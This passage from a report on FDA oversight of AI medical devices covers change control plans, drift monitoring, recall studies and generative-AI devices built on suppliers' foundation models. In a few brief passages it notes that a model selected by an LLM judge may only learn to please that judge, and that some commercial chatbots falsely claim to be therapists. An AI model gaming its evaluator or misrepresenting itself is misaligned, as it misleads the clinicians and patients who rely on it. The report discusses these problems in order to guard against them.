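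*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) gives a much higher rate for 2024 alone, 16.7% (28 of 168 devices). Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The 2025 study used the FDA's list as it stood in May of that year, and the agency adds some devices late, so the study's total for 2024 was probably incomplete. That can't fully explain the difference, because 28 plans in 2024 would leave only 15 for 2023 and 2025 together. The two research teams may have defined a plan differently. Dabek and colleagues cover more devices and more years, so 5.4% is the better overall estimate, but the rate in any one year is uncertain. On either count, at least five in six devices have no plan.

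Dabek and colleagues call this a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers remain unidentified. Inexperience doesn't seem to be the main one, since firms with varying experience had obtained plans. The 2025 study suggests that manufacturers aren't sure how to put the FDA's expectations into practice.

A simpler explanation is that many firms don't intend to retrain their models. A locked model that nobody plans to change needs no PCCP, and writing one means designing tests for updates that may never happen. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) observed that nobody had yet systematically studied how often AI devices were updated, so it's hard to know how many of the devices without plans would have benefited from one. The paper also notes that leaving a model unchanged can put patients at risk.

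### Fibresolve

Fibresolve, from the California company IMVARIA, analyzes chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized it in 2024 through a De Novo request that included a PCCP. IMVARIA later used the plan to make version 2. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares version 2 with the original.

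Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. If those details are missing, the software goes back to version 1.

The plan still uses terms from the 2019 discussion paper. "SaMD Pre-Specifications" list the permitted changes, and an "Algorithm Change Protocol" gives the methods. The protocol required version 2 to meet the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity. Version 2 also had to be non-inferior to version 1, meaning the data had to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more. The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients.

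| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 83 patients with IPF | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity, 217 patients without IPF | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, but it is harder to say that it is better than version 1 because both intervals include zero. It detected 37 of the 83 patients with IPF, three more than version 1, and the two versions agreed on almost 97% of all patients. Among patients whose lung function was still good, both versions detected only 11.8% of the IPF cases, so the added information did not help with the mildest disease.

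A non-inferiority test shows whether a new version is acceptably close to the old one, and a 10-point margin is generous when the starting sensitivity is 41%. The margin wasn't arbitrary, because IMVARIA tied it to the lower end of version 1's confidence interval. But if every version were compared only with the one before it, sensitivity could fall a few points with each update. The fixed target of 30% would eventually stop the decline, though well below where the product started. It is safer to compare every version with the one the FDA originally authorized, as IMVARIA did here.

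### Reused test sets

The same 300 patients' results had supported version 1's authorization, and none of the patients had been in the training data. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a new external validation. They argue that comparing two versions on identical patients is precise and far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision.

The argument is sound for a single planned update. This group of patients was also expensive to assemble, since 94.7% of them had a diagnosis backed by surgical tissue, and requiring a new group every time would defeat much of the purpose of a plan. But repeatedly testing on the same patients makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is exactly 88%, so that it shouldn't pass the head-scan program's test. It has roughly a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If a team tried ten such models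 and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 22%. Results on the same scans are partly related, which lowers the figure, but a pass is still weaker evidence the more often a team uses the test set.

A plan can limit the damage from reusing a test set by requiring the firm to log every run on it, cap the number of runs and replace some of the cases with each update. The FDA's advice to sequester test data helps only if the firm also controls how often developers see the test scores.

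*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a newer problem with testing. Developers increasingly use a large language model as a "judge" to grade another model's answers, and its scores may determine which version goes forward. The FDA asks for a justified reference standard but sets no minimum accuracy for such a judge. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update selected by a judge under a change control plan. It acknowledges that this proposal needs testing, and 19 of its 66 references are preprints. The proposal is still reasonable, because if the same judge is used to select a new version and then score it, a high score may mean only that the model has become better at producing answers that the judge scores highly.

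### What the public can see

Hospitals and patients learn about a plan mainly from the summary the FDA publishes, and these summaries vary in completeness. Of the summaries for the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined, 90% listed the modifications, 83% reported a modification protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Only 72% had all four, so about a dozen of the 43 devices lacked at least one. Of the notification plans, 70% relied on changes to the labeling or instructions and 18% on release notes.

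Details missing from a public summary may still be in the full plan, which the FDA reviews. The full plan may contain trade secrets, so the FDA asks for only a general public description. Trade secrecy is a fair reason to withhold a model's design, but a weaker reason to withhold the acceptance criteria for updates. IMVARIA kept Fibresolve's full design confidential and still published the targets, the margin and the results. A hospital deciding whether to accept an update would find those figures more useful than a statement that a protocol exists.

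### How much a plan can cover

Some of the most valuable improvements can't go into a plan. A manufacturer has to foresee a change well enough to specify it and design its test, often years ahead, and hospitals tend to discover failures that nobody predicted. If the head-scan program misses bleeds in patients with metal implants, retraining under M1 might fix that, but the firm has to file a new submission if the fix needs a second type of scan as an input. The plan also can't cover new diagnoses or new kinds of user.

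Predetermined change control plans are narrow because the FDA can hardly waive review under section 515C for a change that nobody has described. A plan can still allow substantial changes. For example, IMVARIA added three new inputs and a new neural network to Fibresolve without another submission. Changes that an outside supplier makes to a product's underlying model are harder to include because the firm can't easily specify them in advance.

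*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgical society, argues that without predetermined change control plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that would help patients. This argument is most persuasive for routine retraining, where the manufacturer knows what it will change and can collect enough cases to test the change. For a manufacturer that expects to make one large change every three years, a new 510(k) may be less work than a plan.

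## Monitoring a device's performance after release

Drift happens without any change to the software, so change control can't prevent it. The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for public comment, lists causes including changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and hospital infrastructure. It adds that user behavior and new clinical guidelines can also affect how a system performs.

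### How a device gets worse without a code change

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, only the inputs change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, if the wards using the deterioration monitor begin to treat low oxygen earlier, a reading that used to precede an emergency often no longer does, so the model overestimates the risk.

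A firm can detect a change in inputs within days by tracking scanner models or patients' ages, without knowing any patient's diagnosis, but the change may be harmless. To detect concept drift, the firm needs to know what happened to the patients. The FDA's request uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing, so a monitoring plan should define its terms.

The way people use a device can also change. Suppose the head-scan program misses 10% of bleeds, and radiologists reading alone also miss 10%. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, both miss only 1% of bleeds. If the radiologists come to trust the program and catch only half of the bleeds it misses, 5% go undetected. The program's own sensitivity hasn't changed, so a firm that monitors only the program would not detect the problem.

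### What the law requires

Three duties apply after release.

- Complaint handling. The QMSR, through clause 8.2.2 of ISO 13485, requires a manufacturer to record and evaluate complaints, and to investigate them or document why it did not. A complaint is any written, electronic or oral allegation that a released device is deficient, for instance in its performance or usability. An email from a radiologist saying that the program has missed small bleeds since the new scanner arrived is a complaint, even if no patient came to harm.
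- Adverse event reports. Under 21 CFR Part 803, a manufacturer must tell the FDA when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, but it falls to five working days if the firm has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. User error can make an event reportable. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions.
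- Reports of corrections and removals. Under 21 CFR Part 806, a manufacturer has 10 working days to report a correction or removal that it began in order to reduce a risk to health. A software update sent to hospitals can be a correction. If the firm decides that no report is necessary, it must keep a record of the action and its reasons. A PCCP does not replace this report.

Clause 8.2.1 of ISO 13485 requires procedures for gathering information after production, but no general FDA rule requires a firm to measure its model's sensitivity once the device is in use. The FDA can require more for particular devices through conditions of approval, special controls for a device type, or an order for postmarket surveillance under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. For most AI-enabled devices, a firm that never looks for drift in performance may receive no complaints about it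 and so have nothing to report.

### What the FDA recommends and what it has asked

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, which is not binding, recommends that submissions describe, where appropriate, how the firm will collect and analyze performance data, look for the causes of any change in performance, release fixes and inform users.

The September 2025 request for comment has even less weight. The FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose any change in policy. Its questions fall into six groups:

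- the metrics that firms and hospitals use, and over what period;
- the tools and infrastructure for monitoring, including the balance between expert review and automation;
- the sources of data and their quality;
- the events that trigger a closer look, and the response to a decline;
- the effect of users' habits on performance;
- other barriers, incentives and privacy protections.

The FDA was most interested in methods already working at scale in clinical care. It observed that many AI-enabled devices are evaluated mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves in a changing hospital. In a law firm's blog post, *Request for Comments*, Newberger (2025) sees the main concern as whether devices remain safe and effective throughout their life.

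According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress gave the FDA 90 days from the passage of its 2026 appropriations to report on any new legal powers it needs to oversee AI devices after deployment. The FDA's answer matters most if monitoring is meant to compensate for less evidence before release, an idea that comes up with generative AI.

### Monitoring step by step

The example here is a head-scan program that flags 90% of bleeds when it goes into use.

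1. Choose the metric. Sensitivity is the obvious one for missed bleeds, and the firm should calculate it separately for each scanner model and major patient group. It also needs a measure of the whole process, such as the share of bleeds that both the program and the radiologist miss.
2. Set the baseline. The figure from the marketing submission is a start, but the firm should also measure performance at each site in the first months.
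3. Obtain the ground truth, meaning the right answer for each case. For bleeding it may come from a second radiologist the same day. For a lung nodule it may take a biopsy months later.
4. Fix the alarm threshold in advance, along with how often to check. If a firm tests each month's cases separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.
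5. Investigate. Running the locked model on its original test set is a quick first check. If the results are identical, the software is intact and the team can look for changes in scanners, patients, clinical practice or the way radiologists confirm a bleed.
6. Correct the problem. The firm can warn users, change the scanner settings, suspend use on the affected scanner or retrain the model, under a PCCP if it has a suitable one. Going back to an earlier version may not help, because that version would receive the same unfamiliar images.

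Step 3 is usually the hardest. Suppose the program's sensitivity has dropped to 85%, so that it flags 85 of 100 bleeds. The radiologists, who have come to rely on it, find only five of the other 15. The hospital then knows of 90 bleeds, of which the program flagged 85, and calculates a sensitivity of 94%, which is higher than at release even though the program has become worse.

The remedy is to have someone reread a random sample of the scans that the program did not flag, but this takes a lot of work. If one scan in 20 shows bleeding and the program correctly clears 92% of the scans without bleeding, a reader would have to check nearly 120 unflagged scans, on average, to find one missed bleed.

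Tracking only how often the program raises an alert would not solve the problem. With the same assumptions, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% lowers the share of scans flagged from 12.1% to about 11.9%, a change that ordinary variation would hide. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes a research program to develop tools that detect changed inputs, monitor outputs and explain variations in performance. Manufacturers therefore can't yet assume a standard method exists for their product.

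### How many cases it takes to detect a fall

Suppose the firm wants an 80% chance of noticing that sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 85%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The standard approximation for the number of confirmed bleeds is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 252

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Because misses come in whole numbers, a practical rule needs slightly more cases. The firm could collect 270 confirmed bleeds and investigate if the program missed 36 or more. The calculation also assumes that the 90% baseline is exact. If that baseline was estimated from a few hundred test cases, the firm would need more confirmed bleeds.

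If one scan in 20 shows bleeding, it takes about 5,400 scans to collect 270 bleeds, or six months at a hospital that does 30 head scans a day. During that time the program would miss about 13 more bleeds than it would have at 90% sensitivity, and there would still be a one-in-five chance that the fall in sensitivity went unnoticed.

Ten such hospitals that pooled their data could detect the fall in 18 days if it affected all of them. If a new scanner at only one hospital caused it, the pooled sensitivity would fall from 90% to 89.5%, and detecting that would take about 22,600 bleeds, or more than four years. The firm therefore needs pooled data for speed and separate results for each site and scanner. Getting both requires every record to include the site, the scanner and the model version.

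### Studies of recalls

The FDA uses the term "recall" both for removing a product from the market and for correcting it where it is, such as with a software update.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events, and lost or delayed functions for 44. Firms began 79 of the recalls (43.4%) within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices.

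First recalls were also more common early on in the study's survival analysis. About 3.4% of devices had one in their first year, compared with roughly 1.5% a year over the next two. The analysis accounts for new devices having had no time for a late recall, which would make early recalls look common in any group with many new devices.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), and those from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch faster. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more scanners and other machines, which can fail in more ways than software alone. The analysis adjusted for medical specialty and year of clearance but not for this difference in product type.

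*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorized up to August 2024. Firms had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% for standalone software. After adjustment, the combined devices had about 4.5 times the hazard of recall (1.9 to 10.7). Many recalls of AI-enabled devices may therefore have little to do with AI.

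Ren and colleagues' headline finding, on clinical evidence, is weaker. Firms had recalled 2.6% of devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those for which the information was missing. In the full model, missing information was associated with a hazard 1.39 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect. The researchers counted an association as evidence if it had at least an 80% probability of pointing in one direction, a lenient standard.

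The study also found that firms had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, but it did not determine whether those problems led to the recalls. Its data therefore do not establish its claim that use-related problems most often triggered recalls.

The two studies overlap because both started from the FDA's list of AI devices. Ren and colleagues also took their 43 recalls from an earlier paper, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, so that paper isn't separate confirmation. Neither study measured drift. Lee and colleagues had no category for it and left out software updates that firms did not label as recalls. A low recall rate could mean that drift is rare or that nobody is looking for it.

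### What adverse event reports miss

The FDA publishes adverse event reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in a dataset of 823 AI devices cleared through 510(k). Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports. In the paper's table, the four largest product categories account for only 82% of reports, so the table doesn't support the text's claim that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%.

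Basic facts were often missing:

| Information missing from the report | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

AI may not explain the difference. Many of the reports came from people using a glucose monitor at home, and some of these users didn't answer when the company tried to follow up.

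An event's category can also be misleading. Two reports in the sample recorded deaths, but in both the device was apparently not responsible. Another recorded an injury after a heart analysis wrongly came back negative, which the company traced to an analyst's mistake. A small number of reports doesn't mean that a device is safe, either. A remote monitoring platform had only two, and both recorded a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody can calculate rates from these counts without knowing how often people use each product.

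Better forms would fix some of this, but some AI failures are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease when only 30 have it. The device greatly overestimates how many patients in the group are sick, but no single result proves a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Similarly, at 90% sensitivity the head-scan program is expected to miss one bleed in 10, so one more miss doesn't show that its sensitivity has fallen to 85%.

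The researchers propose that manufacturers report every quarter on significant changes in training data or in the conditions of use. They also want manufacturers to check whether similar patients get similar results. Quarterly reports would help with known changes, such as a launch in a new type of hospital, but the researchers acknowledge that the reports would be less useful for changes the manufacturer hasn't noticed.

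Even a report of serious harm may not show what part AI played. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes lawsuits by two stroke victims who allege that AI in the TruDi surgical navigation system contributed to their injuries. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, said the FDA reports show only that a TruDi was in use when an adverse event occurred. This is a fair description of what such reports can establish, so a firm also needs logs of what the software displayed.

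### Who should monitor, and who holds the data

Hospitals and manufacturers gave the FDA different answers. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of the tools they sell. The association asks for standards that set metrics, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to tell users about performance. It says that hospitals can't easily find flaws in a "black box" and that many rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff to try. It also wants the adverse event form to cover differences between the training data and the patients a device now serves.

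Manufacturers' trade groups oppose new duties specific to AI. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that AdvaMed told the FDA the answer is "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI". AdvaMed says the QMSR already provides for postmarket surveillance. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wants special monitoring requirements reserved for special circumstances, according to MedTech Dive.

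The industry is right that the QMSR gives the FDA enforceable requirements, and that one monitoring scheme would not suit every device. But a quality system that relies on complaints will miss a gradual fall in sensitivity, because a complaint usually starts with a single case that someone noticed. The hospitals have a stronger argument that the manufacturer should lead monitoring, since it is legally responsible for the device, knows how the model works and can compare results from many sites.

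A manufacturer can't monitor a device's performance alone. It may have the model's scores, but the hospital has the radiology reports, biopsies and later diagnoses that show which scores were right. HIPAA's privacy rules allow a hospital to give a manufacturer patient data for postmarket surveillance without asking each patient, but don't require it to. Sharing also costs money, and a hospital may not want the manufacturer to hold evidence of the hospital's mistakes.

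The federal government is funding both tools and data collection for monitoring AI-enabled devices. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* describes PRECISE-AI, a program run by the federal health research agency ARPA-H to address the difficulty users have monitoring and maintaining these devices. On December 3, 2026, ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of hospitals will supply 12 months of data for public dashboards and that recruitment runs through March 2027, so results are unlikely before 2028. Hospitals with the staff to take part may also be those that already manage AI well, which would make the results look better than the national picture.

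ECRI has also extended its problem reporting network to AI errors, so clinicians can report incidents there. At a November conference, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, questioned how much protection nominal human review provides, since a hospital cannot learn from a clinician's brief glance at an X-ray how often reviewers catch serious errors. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) adds that a hospital should decide beforehand who can override a device, who can suspend it across a unit and who can declare it safe to use again.

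Until the rules are clearer, the purchase contract is the practical place to settle these matters. It should state which outcomes the hospital will share and how often, who will reread a sample of unflagged scans, and what result triggers an investigation. The hospital should also agree to tell the manufacturer before replacing a scanner, so the manufacturer can test the model on the new scanner's images before radiologists depend on the model.

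## Generative AI devices and foundation models from outside suppliers

A firm can monitor the head-scan program by counting its mistakes, because the program gives one of two answers to one kind of input. A generative AI model produces text, images or other content, and a doctor can ask it almost anything. Many firms build such products on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that often comes from an outside supplier. The supplier can then change the product's behavior even if the manufacturer doesn't change its own code.

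### Why generative AI strains the usual evidence

Device testing has traditionally relied on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's view that the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical". For example, a diagnostic assistant might read a patient's notes and suggest diagnoses to an emergency doctor. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a million ways, and each doctor will word the question differently.

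These models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose an AI assistant mentions a possible lung clot in 95% of its answers about one patient. A single test will probably pass, but five runs would all pass only 77% of the time. A test report therefore has to state how many times the team ran each case and how it scored mixed results. Some answers will also contain hallucinations, which are false statements that look authentic.

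Generative AI devices are harder to keep within their intended use. A chatbot that the FDA cleared only to suggest diagnoses can still give advice on chemotherapy, which the head-scan program can't do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a conversation that starts with general information and becomes more directive. A manufacturer has to build limits into the product and then test whether they still work in a long conversation with a persistent user.

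### From the advisory committee to the 2026 paper

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, held its first meeting in November 2024, on generative AI devices. MedTech Dive reported that the American Medical Association (AMA) asked the agency to require ongoing validation of AI tools. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that after the meeting the device trade group AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways.

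The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices. MedTech Dive reports that William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions and took comments until October 19. Many people had expected draft guidance instead, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

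The FDA states on its web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy change and sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. For now, a generative AI device has to meet the same statutes and regulations as any other device.

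### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests judging each function on two scales. One is how independently the function acts:

- it gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for cardiovascular risk;
- it directs someone to act, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care;
- it acts under a clinician's supervision;
- it acts entirely on its own.

The other scale is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps firms get such products cleared, reproduces several of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising a patient whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software takes no action itself. Among agents that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics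 for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would look at what an output does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a firm instruction less directive. It is considering whether the risk is higher when the user is a patient, who may be unable to check the answer. It also treats unnecessary alarms as harmful, so a symptom checker that sent everyone to the emergency department would score badly even though it would never miss a heart attack.

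Covington finds important gaps in this scheme. The FDA does not explain how a position on the two scales relates to classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each position would require. The scheme also does not help a developer decide whether a function is a device, so the decision-support criteria still govern that question.

### Testing competency

The agency's main idea for premarket review is a "competency-based" approach that borrows from the training and licensing of doctors. Digital Health Insights explains that medical schools can't test students on every patient they will ever meet, so they test a range of skills and then supervise the students' practice.

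The manufacturer would first benchmark the device by running it through large sets of reusable, nonclinical tests. The FDA lists ten elements in four groups, and the manufacturer would choose those that fit the device's use and risk.

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whether the device recognizes emergencies in time; stays within its purpose when users or attackers push it; and admits uncertainty |
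| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; follow-up questions and analysis; calculations such as a dose adjusted for kidney function; clear communication |
| Generalizability | Consistency over repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations; performance across patient groups, dialects and accents |
| Agentic conduct, for devices that carry out tasks | Safe planning, recognizing errors in the tools it uses, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step |

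The manufacturer would test the finished device, not the foundation model alone. A foundation model's high score on a medical exam therefore proves little about a product, because the manufacturer's instructions to the model, document search, safety filters and screen design all affect what the doctor sees. The FDA also warns that the questions in public benchmarks may have been in the model's training data, or may have become too easy to separate good models from better ones.

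Clinical confirmation would follow, in one of five forms. From the least to the most demanding, they are:

1. running the device on past patients' records;
2. "shadow deployment", in which the device works on live cases but nobody treating the patients sees its output;
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients;
4. review by clinicians of the device's work on real cases;
5. a prospective clinical study.

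Not every device would need a prospective study. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a typical clinician in practice. The law firm WSGR notes that the paper also raises the possibility of measuring the doctor and the software as a team, or comparing the result with the care a patient would otherwise get. The latter comparison could favor a mediocre device where there is no specialist, so the choice of comparison may matter as much as the score.

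In a discussion paper, the FDA says it expects whoever grades the answers to be independent, and would expect the same of a large language model (LLM). Innolitics, which has promoted LLM graders since 2024, takes this to mean that an independent, qualified LLM grader is admissible, but a discussion paper can't make anything admissible.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be essentially verification and validation under new names. Lenz's main criticism is that the FDA skips the earlier step of discussing how to write design inputs for a device whose answers vary. Pass marks should come from those inputs. The omission is serious because the QMSR already requires inputs to be unambiguous. "Suggests sensible diagnoses" would fail that requirement. "Names a lung clot in at least 95% of answers, over 20 runs of each case in set LC-2"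 could meet it, but someone still has to decide which cases belong in the set.

### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

In the paper's most contested sentence, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks in return for more monitoring. This monitoring could involve repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after certain changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift. The FDA also asks whether supervisory software could do some of this work, and how to test that software.

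Innolitics argues strongly for relying less on premarket studies and more on monitoring after release. It says a premarket study covers one model version and one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, whereas monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy's clients would benefit from this approach, but the point about unpredicted failures is sound. However, patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Even for the much simpler head-scan program, one hospital would need about six months to detect a five-point fall in sensitivity, and a generative device has many more ways to fail.

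Lenz doubts the agency will follow through. Earlier FDA guidance on benefits and risks already allowed some questions to wait for postmarket data, but in Lenz's experience the device center has been reluctant to accept that. Lenz also notes that the QMSR requires verification after release when a design changes, while a generative device may drift without a discrete change, so the regulation may need an update.

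The FDA is considering a range of controls for changes, from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorization before the change is made. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could cover some changes between those extremes. Question 24 is about how manufacturers should detect and assess changes that a foundation model's developer makes.

### A supplier replaces the model overnight

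Suppose the FDA has cleared the diagnostic assistant through a 510(k), with no PCCP. The assistant sends each question over the internet to a supplier's model. It requests the model by a general name that always points to the supplier's newest version. One night, the supplier points that name to a new model. The next morning, doctors are using a product that the manufacturer has never tested, even though the manufacturer has not changed any code.

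The existing rules hold the manufacturer responsible for a supplier's changes. Clause 7.3.9 of ISO 13485 requires the manufacturer to review, test and approve a change before it takes effect, which is impossible if the supplier has already made the change. The 510(k) regulation applies to a device that is "about to be significantly changed or modified" in its design or components, and it makes no exception for changes by a supplier. The supplier usually has no matching duty, because Part 820 does not apply to firms that make only components.

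A new model could plainly affect which diagnoses the assistant suggests, so under the FDA's 2017 guidance the manufacturer should expect to need a new 510(k) before it keeps the new version in use. Its work on Wednesday would run roughly as follows:

1. Return to the old model if the supplier still offers it. Restoring the cleared version is unlikely to need a submission. If the old model is gone, the safest course is to switch the function off and tell the hospitals.
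2. Use the logs to find every answer that came from the new model.
3. Run the regression tests on both models, if possible, and compare the results by type of case.
4. Check whether any patient came to harm, and whether the firm has to report an adverse event or a correction to the FDA.
5. Record the incident, the decisions and the reasons, then fix the control that failed.

#### Version pinning

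The simplest protection is to request a specific, dated version of the model (called pinning). The manufacturer should also log the version identifier returned with each answer and block answers from any other version. For outside software that the manufacturer did not develop under the standard, IEC 62304 requires a record of the title, the maker and the exact version, which a name that means "the newest model" does not identify.

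Even if the manufacturer pins a version and the model's parameters stay fixed, the supplier may change the safety filters or the software that runs the model without changing the identifier. The supplier may also retire the version. If it gives six months' notice and a new 510(k) takes 142 days, the median for AI-enabled devices in 2025, the manufacturer has about 40 days to choose a replacement, test it and write the submission. A PCCP could remove the wait for a new 510(k) if it covered the move to a successor model and the manufacturer controlled the date of the switch. It would not cover the overnight change, which was released without testing.

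A manufacturer can avoid being forced to retire a model by running its own copy of one whose developer has released the parameters. It can then keep the file and its hash for as long as it needs them, but it has to pay for the computers, secure them and maintain an aging model by itself.

#### Supplier controls and notice clauses

ISO 13485 also has binding clauses on purchasing. Clause 7.4.1 requires the manufacturer to evaluate and monitor suppliers in proportion to the risk. Where applicable, clause 7.4.2 requires a written agreement that the supplier will notify the manufacturer before making changes that affect whether its product meets the purchase requirements. Under clause 7.4.3, a manufacturer that learns of a change must determine whether it affects the device.

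The purchase requirements therefore need care. If the contract asks only for "a language model available 99.9% of the time", the new model meets it and the supplier owes no notice. A useful contract would specify:

- the exact version, and a minimum period for which the supplier will keep it available;
- notice of changes to the parameters, filters or serving software, with the length of notice in days;
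- an overlap in which the manufacturer can test both versions;
- a version identifier with every answer, and logs that the manufacturer can obtain after an incident;
- prompt warning of serious faults that the supplier or its other customers discover.

If a large supplier won't negotiate, a small manufacturer has to decide whether a model that could change without warning is acceptable for the intended use. The risk analysis for an emergency diagnostic tool is unlikely to support using such a model. It may be acceptable in a tool that drafts appointment letters, which probably isn't a device.

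#### Regression tests

A contract gives the manufacturer a claim against the supplier, but doctors may still get bad answers before anyone notices a breach, so the manufacturer also needs its own checks. In October 2024, Innolitics published draft questions for the FDA, including whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change.

Nightly tests help, but they can miss problems. If the assistant's test runs at 10 p.m. and the supplier changes the model at 11, doctors could use the new model for 23 hours before the next test. The test may also be too small to catch rare errors. Suppose the new model makes one dangerous suggestion in every 500 consultations, an error the old model never made. A test with 200 representative cases has about a 67% chance of missing it. The manufacturer would need about 1,500 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least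 one such error. If hospitals use the assistant 3,000 times a day, doctors would meanwhile receive about six dangerous suggestions daily.

Nightly tests are best used to detect large changes in the supplier's model, together with a check of the version identifier on every answer. A manufacturer can add test cases for the worst known hazards, such as mistaking a lung clot for a panic attack. These make the tests more likely to catch expected failures but do little to catch unexpected ones.

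### What the manufacturer cannot see

Even with a pinned version and a good contract, a manufacturer normally can't inspect the supplier's training data, so it can't rule out that the data include its own test cases, particularly if those cases came from published reports. It may not know which patient groups the data underrepresent, what failures the supplier found in testing, or exactly what changed between two versions. It also has to trust the supplier that the version identifier is accurate.

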